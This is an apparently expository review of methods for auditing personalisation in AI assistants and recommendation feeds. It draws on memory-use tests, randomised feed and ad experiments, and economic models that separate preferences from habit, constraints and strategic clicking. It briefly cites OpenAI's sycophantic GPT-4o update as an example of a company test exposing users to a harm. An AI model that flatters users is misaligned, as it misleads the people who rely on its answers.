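An assistant may be wrong to use a fact it remembers. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The assistant records that the user is vegetarian, and it filters out beef three weeks later when he wants a steakhouse for his own birthday.

ConMem tests a memory before an assistant keeps it. A language model writes three requests that the user might make in the future. The memory should help with one and make no difference to another. In the third, something has changed, such as the person the request is about. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. A judge then picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory, and a separate check establishes whether the memory caused the difference.

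Each request adds or subtracts points. Useful personalisation earns 1 point on the request where the memory should help, for instance, and a harmful use of the memory costs 1.5 points on the request where something has changed. If the note about vegetarian food helped once, made no difference once and did harm once, the average would be:

(1 + 0 − 1.5) / 3 ≈ −0.17

The score is negative, so the assistant would not store the note.

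Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. It agreed with the users in 75.2% of cases, slightly more than the 72.2% an assistant would have reached by storing everything. ConMem rejected only 39% of the memories that users did not want. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for wanted and unwanted memories, it scored 64%, while an older method called MemoryBank scored 68%. ConMem's balanced accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Qwen3.8-Max.

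The most useful result for auditors is that agreement with users fell to 55% in a version without the check on what caused the difference. Two answers to the same request can differ for reasons unrelated to the memory, so an auditor who compares only one answer from each condition may credit the memory with a random improvement. Asking several times in each condition would show how much the answers vary regardless of the memory.

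*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) varied how relevant a memory was. In its test, RPEval, a model receives a request and a stored preference and has to decide whether to ignore the preference, blend it into a more general answer or let it determine the answer. If someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep, the model should ignore that preference. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although they were instructed to consider whether the preference applied.

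GPT-5, the newest of the four, scored 12%. When it received three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, it almost never ignored all of them, whereas people did so in 75% of cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring information about a user. Four models are not enough to establish this, and the smallest one scored lowest.

### Who judges whether the memory helped

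Users may disagree with all these scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the person's memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, users preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and found the two about the same in the rest. When the researchers told it to personalise wherever possible, users preferred the answer with memory in 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the memory made a substantial difference, so the figures do not show how often it matters in everyday use.

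Automated judges chose the memory-based answers substantially more often than the users did, even though the judges could read the same memories. When a user had a clear preference, a language model acting as judge agreed with it only 59.6% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because people are not entirely consistent. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, and they chose the same side in only 74% of those where they had expressed a strong preference.

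This affects how far an auditor can trust the memory audits above, since all of them used language models for at least some of the scoring. Language models seem reliable enough for questions of fact. Jarin and colleagues had people label 500 answers by whether they revealed a planted fact, and GPT-4.1 agreed with 99% of the labels. But whether using the fact improved an answer depends on what the user wants, and an auditor who leaves that judgement to a model will probably overestimate how much users benefit from personalisation.

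### Simple users and short-lived results

The TikTok accounts liked every matching video for ten days. A real 16-year-old would get bored with some of them, follow a friend's link or discover a new interest, and her feed would adapt to that as well. Finding out whether the feed changes her tastes requires studying real users, for example through experiments.

Solarova and colleagues originally had a fourth pair of accounts, scripted to show an interest in politics, but these accounts' feeds unexpectedly narrowed to topics such as AI-generated satire and political disputes in Pakistan. The researchers left the pair out because the model often misclassified these videos and they found the videos hard to label themselves. This was reasonable, but it may have removed one of the more striking cases of adaptation from the results.

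Synthetic users are also simpler than real ones. Each TikTok account was new and had a single interest, and all of Jarin and colleagues' results come from two invented people. Ma and colleagues instructed their simulated users to bring up relevant past experiences, which real people often don't do. Someone who shares her account with her children, or who gave up meat last year and has since resumed eating it, would be harder for both the assistant and the auditor to handle.

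The results also go out of date quickly. Jarin and colleagues had to exclude Meta AI and Perplexity, which had long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since its release in 2025, so the RPEval scores describe models that many people no longer use. The TikTok results come from the desktop website, where some advertisement labels differ from those in the phone app. Solarova and colleagues have published their analysis code, which will make the audit easier to repeat. A new audit should include identical twin accounts, because without them nobody could tell whether a difference from the December 2025 results was a change in TikTok or noise.

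## Experiments that show what a system does to its users

An auditor needs real people to find out how a feed affects its users, because a sock puppet can only show how the feed responds to a user. Comparing people who use a feature with people who don't is usually misleading, because people choose what they use. In 2023, for example, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the rest and more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%). If the two groups also differed in their politics, the feeds might not have been the cause.

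Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Nobody can observe how the people in one group would have turned out with the other feed, so the other group's results serve as an estimate.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a personalised video feed makes people more interested in baking. She first has to decide what to vary. Replacing the whole feed tests an option that users could choose, but it changes the order, the sources and the amount of popular material at once. Switching off only the feed's use of the viewer's profile would isolate the effect of personalisation, but it usually requires the company's help.

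The comparison condition is the baseline. If the other group gets a chronological feed, for instance, the experiment can't show how either feed compares with having no feed.

An auditor should measure the outcome off the platform, with a survey or a test menu that is the same for both groups, because the experiment changes what people can click on.

To find out whether an effect lasts, she needs a follow-up period. Suppose that after eight weeks, people with the personalised feed pick baking from the test menu 40% of the time and the others 30%. She then gives both groups the same feed for another eight weeks and repeats the test. If the figures are still 40% and 30%, the effect has lasted, and if they are 31% and 30%, it has almost gone. The common feed must not use the profiles from the first eight weeks, because it would then keep showing baking to the people who had watched it, and the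 treatment would continue.

A company can also keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older or non-adaptive version for months. An ordinary A/B test compares a new version with the previous one, often over a short period. If each update raised late-night viewing by 0.1 percentage points, every test might miss the increase, but 50 updates would add 5 points, which a comparison with the holdout could reveal. The company has to stop the holdout's ranking model from retraining on other users' clicks, or the old version will gradually learn from behavior that the new one has influenced.

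### Swapping people's advertisements

Outsiders cannot create a holdout, but they can change what volunteers see in their browsers. Lam, Pandit and colleagues did this with online advertising in *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023). They define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit, in which auditors vary a system's inputs and observe its outputs, combined with a user audit, in which auditors vary what people see and observe how they respond.

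The 244 people who completed the study were Americans who regularly used Chrome on a computer. In the first week, a browser extension recorded the advertisements each person received. In the second week, it replaced each person's advertisements with those of a randomly chosen partner. This disrupted the targeting but kept the advertisements realistic, since each set came from a real person's browsing. After each week, participants rated their interest in a sample of advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7, and how well they felt the advertisements represented them. Clicks would have been of little use as a measure because participants clicked only 123 of roughly 315,000 advertisements.

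People rated their own advertisements higher than the swapped ones. Average interest was 3.89 for a display of the advertisements they had seen in the first week and 2.74 for a display of the swapped ones from the second week. The rating for representation fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Even their own advertisements scored close to the neutral 4, so the targeting had limited success. The drop in interest appeared larger for women (1.34 points) than for men (0.93).

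But people seemed to warm to their partner's advertisements. When they rated advertisements one at a time, their interest in their partner's rose by 16.9% over the week of exposure, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage of targeted advertising may come from repetition. If so, a company that compares familiar advertisements with unfamiliar ones will overestimate how well it has identified people's existing tastes, because its earlier advertisements will have produced some of the interest it measures.

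The evidence that participants warmed to other people's advertisements is weaker than the evidence that they preferred their own. Participants showed that preference in a single survey before the swap, whereas the warming is a change between two weeks, and everyone's advertisements were swapped in the second. Without an unswapped group, Lam and colleagues cannot rule out that ratings of other people's advertisements would have risen anyway, for instance because a sale had started or because participants used the scale differently the second time. Ratings of participants' own advertisements barely changed, which makes it less likely that participants were rating everything higher. However, the swap also took those advertisements away, which may have affected their ratings too.

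In the main model, the two weeks differed significantly in recognition, but not in interest or representation. However, the model averaged over both kinds of advertisement, so a rise for one and a fall for the other could partly cancel out. The size of the rise is also unclear. Lam and colleagues describe it as more than one point on the scale, but a 16.9% rise ending near the reported average of 2.93 would be only about 0.4 points.

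If exposure made participants warm to their partners' advertisements, they should have preferred the ones they had seen to those that loaded further down the page, out of sight. In the second week, participants slightly preferred advertisements they hadn't seen, but these included their own targeted ones, so the result is hard to interpret. Leaving half the pairs unswapped would have tested the effect of exposure better than any reanalysis could.

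### Five days of advice from a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, included a control group for personalisation. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a description of the person based on a survey taken before the study, and the third, the control, received no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

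Participants felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by an average of 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first and the fifth. The standardised effect was 0.19 per session. (The unit is the standard deviation left after the model accounts for differences between participants, so these effects look larger than they would against the full spread of answers.) Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.15 per session, its usefulness by 0.12, the reported intimacy of the conversations by 0.12 and willingness to take its advice by 0.08.

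Personalisation made little difference to most of these outcomes. Average closeness was 4.22 with the survey-based version, 4.18 with the memory-based one and 4.16 without personalisation. Participants did notice the personalisation, with effects of 0.67 and 0.79 on how personalised they found the chatbot, so a failure to personalise does not explain the similar scores. The next table shows differences from the non-personalised group in the same standardised units, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

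| Outcome | Memory-based | Survey-based |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the AI | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the AI | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| How creepy the chatbot seemed | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |

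The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster among those using the memory-based version, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. People using the survey-based version were more comfortable asking human experts for advice by the end than the non-personalised group was (0.29).

Both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session (−0.35 and −0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off by seeming to know them already, but the memory-based version had nothing to remember in the first session. As they acknowledge, its different instructions may explain the gap, and the same could be true of the survey-based version.

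Personalisation may still have small effects despite the null results. The researchers planned for 1,140 participants in order to detect effects of 0.30, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. Calculated from the published figures, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of survey-based personalisation on closeness runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 points, so the effect is probably smaller than the 0.6-point rise over the week. Some of the positive results may be due to chance, because the researchers corrected for multiple tests only on the outcomes they had registered in advance, and the two significant rows in the table were exploratory.

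The finding that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation has the same weakness as the advertisement swap. Everybody talked to an AI every day, so no randomised comparison shows what five days of exposure did. Over those days, the topics also moved from the values people look for in a relationship to their boundaries with a particular person, which may have made the later conversations more intimate. A fourth group that wrote about the same topics without an AI would have helped. The measurements ended after the fifth session, so they don't show how long any of the changes lasted.

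### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, so some had to switch. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics in a separate survey. The researchers analysed people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. About 85% said they had complied.

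Among people who started with the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, those who were switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Neither their party identification nor their hostility towards the other party changed detectably. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

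Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among people who started with the algorithmic feed, attitudes differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between those who switched and those who stayed. This group was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the study, 60% more of the posts in these participants' chronological feeds would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, so part of its influence would remain.

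The experiment did not directly test whether turning the algorithm off undoes the effects of turning it on, because the two results come from different people and nobody had it turned on and then off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in ways that made them react more strongly. Weighting the two groups to have the same demographic make-up did not remove the difference in results, but weighting cannot adjust for traits such as a desire for control. A direct test would start with people on the chronological feed, turn the algorithm on for a random group, and turn it off again for half of that group after seven weeks.

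The result still changes how an auditor should read earlier studies. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. This experiment tested the removal of an algorithm from people who had already used it, so it provides much less evidence about what the algorithm did when they first encountered it. Studies in which people leave a platform have found some political effects, perhaps because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. For instance, people who deactivated Facebook for a study in 2018 became less polarised.

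### Measuring how far a platform can move people

These experiments each test one change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company could move its users if it chose the most effective change available:

P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here *z(u)* is what user *u* does now, and *z_f(u)* is what the user would do if the company took action *f*. The formula measures the distance between the two, averages it over all *N* users, and takes the largest average that any available action could produce (strictly, the supremum). The auditor chooses the users, the behaviour, the actions and the measure of distance. She doesn't need to know the company's objective or define its market. Defining the market is often the hardest part of a competition case.

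Suppose three people watch baking videos for 10, 5 and 20 minutes a day, and an action changes those times to 16, 5 and 12. Individual viewing changes by 6, 0 and 8 minutes, an average of about 4.7, but average viewing falls by only 0.7 minutes. An experiment that compares group averages would measure only the 0.7, because it cannot observe the same person under both conditions. Its result is a lower bound on the average individual change and may be far below it. Testing a single action also gives only a lower bound, since another action might have changed people's viewing more.

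A company may gain by making its users more predictable, but Hardt and colleagues prove that its performative power limits this gain. In their simple market model, a monopoly that can personalise has the most performative power, while two companies offering perfect substitutes can have none.

For online search, Hardt and colleagues take a first estimate from existing research on advertising, in which an advertisement's position changed clicks by about 5 per 1,000 showings, or 21% of the baseline. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the wider field, describes a later experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results. Consistently moving a result down distorted the traffic to the first position by up to 66%. To estimate power over a whole market, the auditor also needs to know how much of the relevant traffic comes from search. For example, a shop that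 got half its visitors from search and lost 66% of them would lose 33% of all its visitors.

Performative power covers any change in behaviour, including people clicking a result just because it is at the top, so a high figure does not show that their preferences have changed.

### When users affect each other, leave or get used to a change

These estimates can be wrong if one person's treatment affects another person's behaviour. For example, a woman with the personalised feed might send baking videos to a friend in the control group. The friend may become more interested in baking too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. In a learning system, one group can also affect the other without any contact between users, because a shared model may learn from one group's clicks and change what the other group sees. Auditors can reduce the first problem by assigning whole towns or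 circles of friends to the same group, and the second by training a separate model for each group.

The X experiment involved few enough people that such spillovers were probably small. For the same reason, it could not show what happens when millions of people switch and activists start writing for the algorithm.

Dropout can undo random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group. On X, 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, which remove people from the group that kept more participants until both groups have lost the same share. Removing the highest scores gives one limit on the estimated effect, and removing the lowest gives the other. They concluded that dropout did not explain their results. In the chatbot trial, just under 10% left after the first session, at similar rates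 in all three groups.

Lam and colleagues lost far more participants. Only 244 of the 402 people who set up the extension finished. Some left because they hadn't received enough advertisements or kept the extension running. If others left because they disliked their partner's advertisements, those who remained would have been unusually tolerant of them.

A novelty effect is a reaction to the change itself, which fades as people get used to it. People's low willingness to take a personalised chatbot's advice on the first day might be a novelty effect, since the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth. Effects can also grow, because a new habit or a new set of followed accounts takes time to build. An auditor should therefore report the effect week by week. If it is still growing or shrinking when the experiment ends, the average is a poor guide to what long-term users experience.

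### Exposing people to a suspected harm

When an auditor suspects that a feed harms people, taking it away from existing users is easier to justify than giving it to new ones. But the X results suggest that an experiment that only removes the feed can miss the effects of first exposure. Gauthier and colleagues limited the risk by using only settings that were already available to every user, and a university ethics committee approved the study. Even so, some participants spent seven weeks with a feed that shifted their views, and they may still follow the accounts they found there.

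Companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A small pilot can catch some problems before they reach many people. In Akbulut and colleagues' pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional than they had been, so the researchers changed its instructions before the main trial. Participants learned afterwards which version they had used and could have their data deleted. If the suspected harm is more serious, such as encouraging drug use, the auditor should also exclude people at particular risk, decide in advance what result would stop the experiment, and check on participants afterwards. Deleting people's data does not reverse the experiment's effects on them, so the auditor should also offer to help undo those effects, for example by listing the accounts they followed during the study.

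## Separating preferences from constraints and strategic behaviour

A randomised experiment can show that a feed changed what people do, but not necessarily that they now want something different. A person's choice also depends on which options are available, which ones she notices, how much money, time or effort each one takes, and how she expects the feed to change in response.

### Five reasons for the same click

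These influences fit into a simple formula. Among the videos that are on the menu and that she notices, a viewer clicks the video *j* with the highest value of:

*u*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) + *s*(*j*)

Here *u* is how much she likes the video. The cost, *c*, can be money, time, effort or trouble with friends. The last term, *s*, is what she expects to gain from the feed's response to her click. It can be negative, for example if she fears that clicking on one cat video will bring her fifty more.

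Suppose that five viewers each click on a baking video and not on a comedy video:

| Viewer | Likes baking | Likes comedy | What else affects the choice | Total for baking | Total for comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | Nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Beth | 4 | 6 | Comedy is not on her menu | 4 | – |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | She doesn't notice the comedy video | 4 | – |
| Dana | 4 | 6 | The comedy video is much longer, which costs her 3 points | 4 | 3 |
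| Eva | 4 | 6 | She wants more recipes in next week's feed, which is worth 3 points | 7 | 6 |

The log contains five identical clicks, although only Ana prefers baking. To tell the explanations for the clicks apart, an auditor has to change one influence at a time or find data in which that influence changed for unrelated reasons.

### Could prices alone explain the change?

Economists have long used a consistency test based on "revealed preference". If a person chooses option A when she could have afforded option B, the test assumes that she prefers A. If she later chooses B when she could have afforded A, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

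Videos in a feed are usually free, but reaching them takes effort. Suppose a viewer makes 60 swipes an evening. In March, she needs one swipe to reach a baking video and two to reach a comedy video, and she watches 10 baking videos and 25 comedies (10 + 50 = 60). In June, she needs two swipes to reach a baking video and one to reach a comedy video, and she watches 25 baking videos and 10 comedies (50 + 10 = 60).

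In March, the June selection would have taken her only 45 swipes, so she apparently preferred the March selection. But in June, when she chose the June selection, the March selection would also have taken 45 swipes. The change in effort cannot explain her switch, because she watched more baking after it became harder to find.

If she had watched 40 baking videos and 10 comedies in March, and the reverse in June, her choices would not contradict each other. Each month's selection would have required 90 swipes in the other month, which is more than she makes. The change in how many swipes each kind of video required could alone explain why her selection changed, although her taste might have changed as well.

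The test says whether preferences must have changed, but not by how much. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a method for finding the smallest change in taste that would explain the data. They assume that a person's enjoyment of everything she consumes, *q*, has a fixed part and a part that varies over time:

*u* = *v*(*q*) + *α*ₜ*q*₁

Here *q*₁ is the amount of the good whose appeal may have changed, and *α*ₜ is the change in its appeal at time *t*. A person who has come to like a good more behaves as if its price had fallen to a "virtual price", which is the actual price minus *α*ₜ/*λ*ₜ, where *λ*ₜ is the value to her of one more unit of money (or, in the example, of one more swipe).

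In June, a baking video takes two swipes. If its virtual price is *π*, the March selection totals 10*π* + 25 and the June selection 25*π* + 10. The contradiction disappears only if the March total is higher, which requires *π* to be below 1. The viewer's taste for baking must therefore have grown by the equivalent of more than one swipe per video.

Adams and colleagues also prove that if a consumer buys a different amount of one good in every period, a changing taste for that good alone can explain any set of prices and purchases. Auditors should therefore be cautious about an explanation such as "her taste for baking changed", which fits almost any viewing log. Only the smallest change in taste that the data require is informative.

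They applied the method to smoking in Britain between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became considerably more expensive relative to other goods. Using a yearly survey of about 7,000 households, they followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, split them by education, and looked at light, moderate and heavy smokers in each group.

Higher prices alone could not explain the behaviour of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the taste for tobacco had declined significantly more in the better educated than in the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the decline did not differ significantly by education, and in several years the tastes of the less educated were indistinguishable from their tastes in 1980.

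The survey covered different households each year, so Adams and colleagues had to assume that the heaviest smokers in a group remained the heaviest. Their "taste" also includes anything else that the prices leave out. If employers banned smoking in offices, for example, the method could count the drop in smoking as a weaker taste for cigarettes. An auditor of a feed has the same problem. The auditor needs a record of the menus, including the position and length of every video, because clicks alone do not show what the viewer could have chosen.

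### What people notice

An available option has no effect on someone who never looks at it. Economists call the options a person weighs her "consideration set". *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to learn about this set from people's choices, without asking them what they looked at.

The method relies on a symmetry. Suppose a baking video is playing and a comedy video is one swipe away. If the auditor makes the baking video a minute longer, some viewers switch to comedy. If she makes the comedy video a minute longer instead, some viewers switch to baking. When everyone considers both videos and an extra minute is equally annoying in either, the same number of viewers should switch in each case, as long as the change in length is small.

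Now suppose some viewers look for alternatives only when they get bored. A longer baking video makes them look, and some discover the comedy video. A longer comedy video has no effect on those who never look. If 50 in 1,000 viewers switch when the baking video is longer and 20 switch when the comedy video is longer, the difference suggests that the length of the baking video affects what people consider as well as what they like.

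Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that the size of such asymmetries can be used to infer how likely people are to consider each option. In a laboratory experiment reported in the working-paper version (Abaluck and Adams, 2017), they recovered both preferences and consideration from data on the chosen items alone. They also applied the model to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme for older people.

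A feed would be a harder case than hotel bookings. People choose one hotel from a list with visible prices, but they may watch 200 videos in an evening and see each one for only a second before deciding. The test also detects inattention only when it depends on the features of the options, so a viewer who never scrolls past the first video, however bad it is, may produce no asymmetry. A company can test for inattention more directly by randomising the order of the videos. If people choose a video only when it is at the top, its position is probably a large part of the reason.

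### Habit or a lasting difference between people

People who watched baking yesterday are more likely to watch it today. Watching it may create a habit, or some people may have liked baking more than others all along.

Past viewing can predict later viewing without influencing it. Suppose that on any given day, half of all users have an 80% chance of watching baking videos and the other half have a 20% chance, whatever they did the day before. Of the users who watched yesterday, most belong to the first half, and 68% watch again today. Of those who did not watch yesterday, only 32% watch today. An auditor comparing these two groups could wrongly conclude that watching one day more than doubles the chance of watching the next.

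Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes true from spurious state dependence. In true state dependence, an experience changes a later choice, so an otherwise identical person who had not had it would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, past experience predicts later choices only because of lasting differences between people. He illustrates this with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their urn every day, and red means that the event happens. In the spurious case, people have different urns that never change. In the true case, everyone starts with the same urn, but each red ball a person draws adds more red balls to it.

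With records of the same people over time, a researcher can give each person her own baseline:

today's choice = personal baseline + *δ* × number of past choices + chance

If *δ* is zero, differences between people's baselines explain the pattern. Someone who uses one average baseline for everybody will overestimate *δ*, because people with high baselines also have more past choices.

Heckman studied whether having a job makes married women more likely to have one later. For women aged 45 to 59 in 1968, the estimated effect of recent work was 1.46 in a model that ignored unmeasured differences between the women and 0.136 in one that accounted for them. Ignoring these differences overstated the effect more than tenfold. For women aged 30 to 44, he found no evidence of an effect after accounting for the differences.

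However, a fixed baseline for each person may not be enough. In another version of the urn model, somebody regularly replaces some of the balls at random, regardless of what the person draws. Similarly, a new oven could start a user on a baking phase that would explain both yesterday's viewing and today's. Heckman's data fitted this kind of pattern better than one with permanent differences.

Heckman also had to assume that past choices do not affect the unmeasured differences between people, which he could not test with his data. Even true state dependence, where past choices do affect later ones, need not involve a change in preferences. In a preliminary calculation with a different sample, he attributed 49% of the effect of past work on later work to higher wages, meaning that experience had changed what the women could earn but not necessarily how much they wanted to work. Similarly,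 watching baking videos today leads a feed to offer more of them tomorrow.

### Use that people would rather avoid

A randomised payment can separate habit from lasting differences between people, because the groups are alike on average before it starts. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used this method in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

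Some participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore led people to use them less later, which is good evidence of habit.

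To find out whether people used the apps more than they had planned, the researchers randomly gave some participants the ability to set daily time limits. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately. Of those who could set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept using them until the last weeks of the experiment, which a person with no self-control problem would have little reason to do. Being able to set limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks.

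Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because excess use today also raises demand tomorrow. The figure depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. An unexplained settings page would probably have a smaller effect than the limits in the study, because the participants had chosen to join and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal.

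Individuals differ widely from this average. In a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cause less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They add that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed the problem. An auditor who applied the 31% average to every user of today's feeds would be wrong about many of them.

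Users' self-control problems can also mislead a company that wants to serve them well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model such a company in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The company sees only how much people use its platform, and people's choices in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the first ten minutes of a visit are worth 20 points to a user on reflection, and that each further minute takes away 1 point, although she finds it hard to stop. A 15-minute visit is worth 15 points to her and a 29-minute visit only 1 point. If the company keeps making the feed more absorbing, its usage figures improve until visits reach about half an hour. Beyond that, visits leave her worse off than not visiting at all, and she deletes the app. The model produces the same pattern of steadily rising use followed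 by an abrupt exit.

In the model, some changes to the content increase both engagement and welfare, while others increase engagement but reduce welfare, so the company cannot tell from usage figures alone which kind it has made. An auditor could ask users in the morning to choose what they will watch in the evening, then compare those choices with the ones they make that evening. A large difference would suggest a self-control problem, although people may also change their minds for good reasons, such as a tiring day.

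### Staying because everybody else does

A person may also use a platform mainly because she would be worse off if she quit while others stayed. If all her classmates make plans on Instagram, quitting would mean missing those plans as well as their pictures. Her daily use then shows that she prefers being on Instagram to being left out, but not that she is glad Instagram exists.

Researchers can distinguish wanting a product from using it because others do by asking about two situations. Suppose a student would have to be paid $40 to give up an app for a month while her classmates stay on it, but would pay $15 to have everyone, including herself, off it. The usual measure of a product's benefit to people takes other people's use as given, so it would value her access at $40 even though she would be better off if the app did not exist.

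Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram this way in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with college students whose answers had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, both platforms benefited the students. When the researchers included the harm a platform does to people who stay off it, the effect on welfare was negative. An earlier draft (2023) gives social exclusion as an example of this harm.

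The result concerns whole platforms and college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than other people's do. An auditor who wanted to know why people watch a particular dance trend would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether they would still watch it if none of their friends did. Allcott and colleagues left such social effects out of their model, but point out that they would make self-control problems more harmful, since one person's excess use can draw in others.

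### Clicking to train the feed

Users may also treat a click as an instruction to the system. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) compares naive users, who respond to each song or video in the way they enjoy most at that moment, with strategic users, who choose their responses to get the most enjoyment over a whole series of recommendations. A strategic user may skip something she likes today if doing so will improve later recommendations.

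Only a strategic user should change her behaviour according to what she believes about the algorithm and whether she expects further recommendations. Cen and colleagues varied both factors in an experiment with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme values.

The researchers first told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight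 to how long they listened. The remaining third received no such information.

The player actually chose the songs at random throughout both sessions. If the songs had depended on people's earlier clicks, different behaviour might just have been a response to different music.

Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and click 6.9 more times on other controls such as pause. They also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song, perhaps to give the algorithm more information before the session ended.

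People who hear that an algorithm uses likes may press the like button simply because they think the researchers want them to. The second result is stronger evidence because nobody had mentioned controls such as the pause button, yet people who expected recommendations still used them more.

One finding fits the theory less well, because the information about likes should have mattered most to people who were going to receive recommendations, and Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. The researchers suggest that people may be so used to training Spotify that they do it even when they get nothing in return. Another explanation is that the people who weren't going to receive recommendations might just have wanted to make their taste clear to those running the study.

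About 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on the services they normally use. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music, and others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not flood their feeds. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

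The experiment does not show how common this is on a real feed, where users have to guess how the algorithm works. But it gives auditors a reason to be careful with A/B tests. If people press "like" more often with a new algorithm, they may enjoy its recommendations more, or they may be working harder to correct it.

### What people say they want

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking gave more prominence to emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

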